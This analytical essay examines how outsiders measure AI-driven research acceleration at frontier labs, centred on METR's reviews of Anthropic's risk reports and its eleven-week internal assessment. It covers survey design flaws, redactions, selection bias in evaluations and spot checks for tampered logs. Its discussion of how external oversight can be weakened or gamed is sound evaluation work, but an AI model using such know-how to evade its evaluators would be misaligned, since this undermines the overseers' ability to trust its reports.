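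This would take a lot of experts' time. If five companies each answered ten questions, there would be 50 papers to review, and each would take days. Model usage alone would cost $150,000 at the budget Kirgis and colleagues set. Each question would need more than one grader because reviewers can disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

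## Checking a company's figure from its documents: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Trials and reference tasks require new work that someone else must grade. It takes less work to read what a company has written about its own AI, ask for the data behind it, and judge whether the data support the claim. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage this way in October 2025, according to *Featured Research*. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated R&D twice in the same way. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens.

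Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers it sees, the evidence on each and its safeguards. Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### The survey behind the February report

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lays out the reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI R&D because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher (L4). Anthropic treats AI R&D as an early proxy for other fields because it understands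 AI R&D best. If the model couldn't automate AI research, it presumably couldn't automate weapons research either.

Most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work alone had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

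Five of the 16 participants initially chose something else. Anthropic messaged those five directly to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

### What METR objected to

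The lowest answer covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 people had privately given the model a 30% chance of replacing a junior researcher by the spring, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought it met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning it adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion. It recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

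METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right. If 16 randomly chosen people all reject a statement, up to 17% of the whole staff could still believe it, at 95% confidence. With 100 unanimous answers, that limit would be 3%. But a bigger sample would help little while the lowest possible answer was "less than 50%".

METR also thought it plausible that the survey's framing led staff to understate the model's abilities, but rated this a minor issue. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input for ruling in or out ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4), a stricter tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The table with the key question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

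METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in direct messages than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without any pressure, following up only with the five could lower the number of worrying answers but never raise it. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them.

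METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their work at all, because its 2025 trial found a gap between how fast participants felt they worked and their measured speed. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it could do with better tools.

The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, Opus 4.6 was weaker than they thought, which would support Anthropic's conclusion. The survey's framing and the follow-up messages would have had the opposite effect, making the model look weaker than it was. The answers alone don't show which effect was larger.

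METR's most important objection for measuring acceleration is that ruling out full automation of research, as Anthropic tried to do, does not rule out a dramatic speedup. In METR's example, an AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people decide the overall direction. If deciding the direction takes 10% of researchers' time, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to 10x, even though every respondent could truthfully say that the AI had not replaced the researchers.

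This objection's importance depends on how uplift turns into progress. Anthropic's later estimates for Mythos Preview imply that a 10x uplift would speed up progress by only about 1.5x, if progress grows as a power of uplift. METR considers a massive acceleration possible in such a case. Its objection is still a good one, because the survey gave no information about partial acceleration of any size.

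METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI R&D is a good early proxy for other fields. It thought this was probably true but said it lacked the expertise in fields such as biological weapons to check.

It graded Anthropic's main claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
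| That is enough to call the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from this route is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| It would stay very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

The second row contains the objection about partial acceleration. METR could agree with the third claim without accepting the second because it had other reasons to think the risk was very low.

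### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. But by the time it finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months, and nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR had also measured the model's time horizon itself.

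Anthropic had privately shared other useful information, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, an analysis of how staff used it, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR found this material made the risk look meaningfully lower, but METR still thought it needed outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have raised some of its objections to "critical", the grade for problems that change the conclusion.

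The lack of alarming reports is reasonable evidence about a model that millions of people can try. It is much weaker evidence about what the model could do after three months of work on its tools, because Anthropic had newer models to work on by then. It is no evidence about a model that only the company's staff can use.

### What changed between the original and updated reviews

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the updated one covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR recommends the original to readers and promised another update if Anthropic's actual changes affected METR's opinion.

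Two objections appear only in the original. One concerns the sentence about "none of the participants". Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a no. METR pointed out that the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR rated the miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

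The other was minor. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the report, which made the result sound stronger. A model that can't replace a researcher after modest work on its tools might still do so after extensive work. METR expected Anthropic to add the word.

The expected changes cut the number of significant issues from five to four and minor ones from four to three. Anthropic could fix those two issues by editing a few words, but most of the remaining seven required a better survey or different evidence.

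METR needed only modest access. A small team received a private supplement to the report on 6 March and discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then published the reviews on 8 May. Their confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

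### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic had to address speed more directly in its next *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, because it had revised its threshold for automated R&D to make clear that it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities. According to a post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", though with less conviction than before.

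In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that this is relative to how fast the work would go without AI.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97x acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

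METR's criticism is fair. If Anthropic's overall estimate were also 1.97x, with a standard error of about 20%, the chance that the true figure was above two would be 47%. If the estimate also tended to run 10% too high, as Anthropic's comment might suggest, the chance would fall to 29%. The public claim, "Not yet by a factor of 2", would then probably be true, but it left out the doubt that the private wording conveyed.

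When a figure is this close to the threshold of two, the baseline matters as much as the measurement error. If the indicator compared the present with a period when AI was already speeding up progress by 5%, the speedup relative to no AI would be 1.97 × 1.05, or about 2.07x. If extra staff and computing power alone would have raised the rate by 10%, AI's own contribution would be 1.97/1.10, or about 1.79x.

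METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July. METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because companies set early warning thresholds to prompt stronger safeguards before the danger is high.

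METR based its November verdict on more than reading documents. It wrote the review as part of its eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic, with access to extensive other data, and published its own estimate of acceleration, roughly twofold by October, on the same day as the review. The terms were also better than in the spring. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

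The verdict came just over 16 weeks after the date it describes. In the meantime, Anthropic had published newer figures. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speedup of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from the card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smaller line. Nothing in the public documents suggested that the July models might already have reached 2x.

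The review also depended on Anthropic's invitation. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report when thezvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Which errors need a new measurement

Anthropic already had the correct information when it miscounted an answer, left out the word "modest" and omitted a doubt from the August report. In each case, an outsider with access to the files could compare them with the published text. This check takes little enough work to repeat for every report, and a company will probably write more carefully if it expects to be checked.

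The survey's biases are harder to correct because the information needed doesn't exist. To find out how much the wording mattered, Anthropic would have to give a neutral version to a random half of the respondents and compare the answers. If the original wording drew worrying answers from 31% of people, as it did before the follow-up, and the neutral one drew them from 50%, the company would need about 100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. This would measure only the effect of the wording. Finding out whether staff are right about the model would take a trial or a test of the model on a sample of the work that L4 researchers do.

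Some better evidence may already sit in a company's records. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance) and spending on the different inputs to AI R&D. In the normal year of Anthropic's policy example, computing power and efficiency each grow 3x. If efficiency grew 9x in one year while computing power still grew 3x, the combined gain would be 27x instead of 9x. Algorithms would be improving twice as fast as before, but overall progress only 1.5 times as fast:

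$$\frac{\ln 27}{\ln 9} = 1.5$$

A reviewer could do this calculation from internal data without asking anyone how productive they feel. But the company would have to measure efficiency in the same way every year, and the result wouldn't show whether AI had caused the change, because an unusually good idea from a person would have the same effect on the numbers.

Document reviews would also be hard to use for comparing companies. An evaluator could apply METR's grades for reasoning and evidence at every company and ask each one to run the same neutral survey. The grades would show how well each company had supported its claim, but a company with a carefully argued claim of 1.3x could still be moving faster than one with a badly argued claim of 1.8x. Reviewers also need a detailed written claim to examine, and a company can avoid scrutiny by publishing less.

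Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on 5 November that the company would release its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stands against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

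## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside attempt so far to estimate how much AI is speeding up research at AI companies. A small METR team studied Anthropic's internal research data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gives diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Going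 much faster would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

### What METR could see

Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected its progress to keep accelerating, according to McCandlish. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, but thezvi quotes METR's summary, which includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
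- past data on algorithmic efficiency, and on how strong models were after pre-training and after reinforcement learning
- training compute, the computing power that goes into training models, in many areas
- staff numbers, and which staff contributed to which advances
- staff surveys of uplift, counts of code written, and spending on agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI did autonomously

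This was much closer to the evidence METR had asked for in the spring.

The team also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics that the two sides had agreed in advance, leaving out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out, so it could not check their scores by testing them.

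Two Anthropic researchers met the team often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes the two researchers know more than anyone else about measuring acceleration at the company. An outsider could hardly have made sense of so much internal data in eleven weeks without such help, but the help also made METR dependent on Anthropic's own experts to explain the company's figures.

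### The benchmark calculation

The only large piece of evidence that readers can examine is a trend in test scores. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one number, the AECI, which is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Indexes of this kind usually assume that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

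$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves task } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - d_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $d_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success, and if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%. Nobody observes either quantity directly, so a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, then rescales the abilities to convenient numbers. On Epoch AI's own index, for example, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about four months later, scores 130.

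METR compared how steeply the AECI rose before and after October 2025. A simple way to write such a comparison is

$$\text{AECI}(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\, t - t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is October 2025. The slope is $b$ before that date and $b + c$ after it, so the acceleration is $(b + c)/b$. METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a critic who redrew METR's chart puts the later slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. Anthropic's models therefore gained in one year roughly what they used to gain in two.

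A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can do. If that length used to double every seven months, a slope 1.9 times as steep would make it double about every 3.7 months.

The slope depends on which models are included and how they are dated. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the three unreleased models that matter most here are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

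### How far the estimate moves

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to convert test results into points on the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

Suppose the index stretches the top of the scale too much, so that a recent gain of 29 points should count as only 17. The acceleration would then be 17/15, or 1.1x, even though every model had solved the same tasks. Most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the scores give little reason to prefer one to another. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at around twice the old speed. That is consistent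 with a range of 1.1x to 2.9x if most of the results lie near the middle.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports another result, in which the acceleration falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other developers' models. The several ranges in circulation answer different questions:

| Figure | What it describes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | Rise in Anthropic's AECI after October 2025, compared with before | 1.5x to 2.8x (95% confidence interval) |
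| The same | Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| 1.4x | The trend with other developers' models included | not given |
| About 2x | METR's overall judgment, using all the evidence | 1.3x or 3x "would not surprise" the team |

thezvi calls the last range a confidence interval, but it is looser than that. METR wrote only that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to either end. Most of the staff on the project agreed on about 2x, and some did not.

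### Why other companies' models lower the figure

Adding rivals' models changes the baseline. Suppose that before October 2025 the best models from all companies together improved by 21 points a year, while Anthropic's improved by 15. A current pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.4 times the old rate for all companies.

METR offers two explanations for the gap. Some of Anthropic's gains may have come from adopting methods that others already used, in which case its pace should slow once it catches up. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that their earlier scores exaggerate how fast the field was improving and 1.4x is too low. New private tasks could help separate the two explanations, because heavily tuned models should do worse on tasks they have never seen, but METR set none.

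The blogger nostalgebraist argues in detail that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The best scores across the industry on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step. OpenAI accounted for that change. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025, a change visible from its public models alone. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later.

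That would explain why the line bent, but it explains less of what METR found later in 2026, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so its disagreement with nostalgebraist is about what has kept the pace high since. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

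### A jump or a steeper line

Another objection concerns Claude Mythos. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line through the later scores mixes that jump with the steady pace. After allowing for the jump, Ord gets about 1.4x. (This has nothing to do with the 1.4x from adding other companies' models.)

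The estimated speedup depends on the size of the jump. If Anthropic's models gained 29 points in a year and the old pace was 15, a jump of 8 points leaves 21 points of steady progress, or 1.4x the old pace. Anthropic's earlier analysis put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its previous models, and Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, only about one point above it. Subtracting 5.8 points instead of 8 gives about 1.5x, which may be too low because part of the 5.8 points could be real acceleration.

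dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the chart quite well. If AI had only begun to help ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, the slope would be 1.69x. dprkay's own guess is that the pace has recently reached about 2x but that 1.5x is closer for much of 2026. Two of the unreleased models on the chart also have the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart contains fewer independent points than it seems to.

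METR's newest data count against the idea of a single jump. A single jump would put later models on a higher line parallel to the old one, but Models 2, 3 and 4 climbed faster than that. The AI analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says the acceleration shows up only when the internal models are included. nostalgebraist disagrees, because the late-2025 bend is already visible in public scores. The internal models mainly add evidence that the faster pace has lasted.

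Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't assess this reply without that evidence. A reading of 1.4x or 1.5x from the public chart is reasonable, but METR says the private evidence supports a higher figure.

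### How METR got to 80%

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this estimate partly by looking for other causes, and it is confident that computing power was not one. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but steady growth was already part of the earlier pace. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before, and METR found that it had not.

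Hiring is harder to dismiss. One researcher called it probably the biggest factor in the speedup. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's text mentioned hiring. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted so long. That argument works well against one-off events but less well against hiring, which can continue from month to month and speed up as a company grows richer.

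The timing supports AI as the cause, since the line bends at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. One staff member said they now find promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most of the help still comes from AI assisting people, but staff also reported early signs of AI doing research on its own in several parts of model training.

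These accounts explain how AI could speed up progress, but not by how much. Ten quick experiments can all fail, and the tenth may be worth much less than the first. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and METR's 80% figure is its own subjective estimate.

What 80% means in practice depends on the total. If the whole acceleration is 2x, the pace has risen by one old rate, and 80% of that makes AI responsible for an acceleration of about 1.8x. At 1.3x in total, AI's part would be 1.24x, and at 3x it would be 2.6x. (METR doesn't explain publicly whether it divides the increase this way. Dividing the logarithms instead gives 1.74x for the middle case.)

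Anthropic's policy requires both a doubling of the rate of progress and a plausible case that automation is substantially responsible. A share well below 80% might satisfy the second condition, so the total matters more than the share, though both are uncertain.

### Why a 12x poll counts for little

Anthropic's staff reported gains much larger than 2x. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

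METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. One extreme answer can also skew the average. If nine people answer 5x and one answers 75x, the average is 12x. People who gain the most from AI may also be more eager to vote. METR (2026) had already given little weight to a more formal staff survey in its spring review.

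Anthropic's rough April estimates imply that a 40x uplift would double the pace of progress, so even if the 12x figure is correct, progress would speed up by much less than 12x. If the pace grows as a power of uplift, a 12x uplift would speed up progress about 1.6x, and the 6x uplift that staff reported for Mythos 5 would give about 1.4x. The 1.8x speedup that METR attributes to AI would require an uplift of about 23x. Either Anthropic's April estimates understate how much uplift helps, staff gained more than they reported, or METR's figure for AI's contribution is too high.

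METR found its interviews and surveys of Anthropic staff consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. They add little, though, because they would also have been consistent with quite different figures.

### What the index leaves out

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high. One is that the AECI measures tasks with checkable answers, while Anthropic's real research is often harder to grade. Another is that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, the acceleration would be about 1.6x.

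Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks on real work than benchmark trends would predict, and that the gap is growing. He writes that the length of internal OpenAI tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has released less than OpenAI. His criticism bears more on how capable the models are than on whether Anthropic is improving them faster, since a model can fall short of its benchmark scores and still improve at twice the old rate. But if the gap between tests and work keeps widening, real capability must be growing more slowly than the scores.

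The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real effects. According to Rodriguez, METR gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores have not started rising much faster even as AI helps with problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. More automation of research could also raise the pace further.

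METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A two-week assessment might have reached a different conclusion.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, under the same redaction terms as its review of the August risk report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

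METR's section on its process includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away what they covered. The published version and the commentaries on it show roughly where the line fell:

| Subject | Public | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Data that METR received | A summary by type | The detailed description |
| Pace of progress | AECI trend and its ranges | Much of the evidence behind the overall 2x |
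| AI's share | About 80%, timing, some quotations from staff | Most of the reasoning |
| Other causes | Hiring, no change from compute growth | At least one other factor |
| Bottlenecks | No significant one found for 12 months | The analysis |

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because much of it has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it.

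McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right call, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

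The argument for redaction is strongest for specific methods, because a rival that learned which training technique had doubled Anthropic's efficiency could copy it. It is less clear why a rival would gain much from a wider range of acceleration estimates, or from knowing how METR divided the credit between AI and hiring. Anthropic's commercial interest and the safety interest both favor redaction, so readers can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

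thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of getting any report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Brinsa is more troubled by how little outsiders can see and how late they see it, since a company may already be using a model to build the next one while the public knows only the previous generation.

### What changed after publication

The assessment changed some forecasts substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the findings make him think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build it within the next year at about one in three. thezvi had already expected about 2x and changed his views only slightly. The size of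 these changes depends as much on what people believed beforehand as on the strength of METR's evidence. Nobody outside has been able to test the part of that evidence METR found most convincing.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to her that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic had put its speedup in August at less than 2x, although METR calculated 1.97x from one of its private indicators. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now states, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It is still evaluating the implications. The longer analysis that McCandlish promised does not appear to have come out yet.

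### What the assessment could not compare

METR compared Anthropic's present with its past, without a control group working without AI, so everything else that changed at Anthropic after October 2025 is also a possible cause of any difference. Random assignment would remove most of that problem for uplift on individual tasks, but nobody can randomly assign a whole company to a year without AI. For acceleration, the internal records METR used are probably the best evidence available, and they come from Anthropic's actual research.

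METR also set no shared tasks and studied no second company. (On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access under a separate arrangement.) An evaluator could repeat the analysis at OpenAI or Google with the same list of data, but the results would still be hard to compare if the evaluator kept October 2025 as the dividing date.

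Suppose company B went from 8 to 15 points a year in October 2024 and stayed there, while company A went from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025. Each sped up by a factor of about 1.9. But B averaged about 12.4 points a year over the baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025, because it spent 12 of those 19 months at its new pace. The analysis would show a 1.9x speedup for A but only 1.2x for B. An evaluator would need to measure both companies against a period before AI had sped up either of them, and choose that period before seeing the scores.

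## Access, confidentiality and who could require a common test

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran the same pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The assessment did not measure research speed, but its terms, set out in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, are the nearest precedent for a common test.

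### The pilot's terms

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and trends in the pace of progress. METR has therefore seen private data about the pace of progress at four frontier companies at about the same time.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

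METR attached a redaction statement to the public report, saying that no company had removed information important to the conclusions, except in cases the report noted. METR made that judgment itself and calls it subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but the statement did not mention them because METR didn't consider them important enough.

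METR assessed whole companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each release. Both choices would suit a test of research speed, but two other terms of the exercise would not.

Any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. In a test of self-reported figures, the companies whose staff overstated their gains the most would be the most likely to leave. Suppose staff at four companies all report an uplift of 3x, and a trial finds 2.7x, 2.4x, 1.5x and 1.2x. If the two companies with the lowest results withdraw, the remaining measured figures average 85% of the reported ones, and staff would seem to overstate their gains only slightly. The average for all four companies is 65%. Announcing the participants before the trial starts would fix this, because everyone could then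 see who had left.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, although comparing companies is the main purpose of a common test. METR says its work depends on good relationships with them. This influenced its offer of a silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One commenter on the post put it more harshly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator."

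A registered trial would reduce this kind of pressure. The evaluator would still have to decide how hard to argue over a redaction, but the main result would come from a formula that everyone agreed on beforehand.

### What a trial on confidential code needs

In a trial that combines shared tasks with some drawn from each company's own work, the evaluator would need five things from each company. Very little of what the evaluator saw would have to leave the company's premises.

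| What the evaluator needs | What can stay inside | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Names, job titles, the full staff list | How many people took part, refused or dropped out |
| Internal models and tools | The models, their real names and how they work | A codename, and confirmation that the version didn't change |
| Access to code repositories | Code, data, task descriptions and graders' comments | The number of tasks, the rule for choosing them and the share of work off limits |
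| Logs | Transcripts, screen recordings and research plans | The uplift ratio with its interval, and the share of unfinished tasks in each arm |
| The right to publish | Material in categories agreed beforehand | The result, on a fixed date, with a statement about redactions |

Staff time is the largest burden, at about 570 working days per company for a trial with 380 tasks in each arm. The evaluator also has to choose the participants. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that in Apollo Research's pilot evaluation with OpenAI, Apollo can talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. That may be workable for interviews, but in a trial it would let the company influence the result. A company that wanted a high figure could pick its most enthusiastic AI users, and one that wanted to stay below a regulatory threshold could pick employees sceptical of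 AI.

**Models and tools.** The company's staff use its models during the trial, so the evaluator doesn't need to, and in this respect a trial needs less access than the 2026 pilot did. The evaluator does have to confirm that participants used the same AI as in an ordinary week, which it can do by comparing the model versions in the trial's logs with those from the weeks before. The published result doesn't have to identify the model. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR (2026) assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and METR's staff use only that name.

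The shared tasks come with their own code, so the evaluator needs access to the company's code only for the local tasks. The evaluator would do that work on the company's premises and computers, but the company may still withhold some of the code. For instance, Anthropic doesn't let METR's embedded team see details of its model architecture, and much AI research involves changing the architecture.

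The evaluator can calculate how much such a gap matters. Suppose that work on the architecture would take 20% of research time without AI, and that the trial finds an uplift of 2x on the other 80%. If $u$ is the unknown uplift on the hidden part, the overall uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{0.8/2 + 0.2/u}$$

If AI doesn't speed up the hidden work at all ($u = 1$), the overall speedup is 1.67x. If AI makes that work instant, the overall speedup is 2.5x. The company would therefore have to disclose that 20% of the work is hidden, or readers would take 2x as the result for all its research.

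Logs are the most sensitive material, because a transcript of a researcher working with an agent can contain the research idea itself. The evaluator could write the analysis program in advance, publish it, and run it on the company's computers so that only the totals leave. The company could still have altered the logs, but a spot check would catch most large-scale tampering. If a company had falsified 10% of 760 task records and the evaluator checked 30 at random against the screen recordings, the chance of finding at least one false record would be about 96% ($1 - 0.9^{30}$), provided the recordings were genuine.

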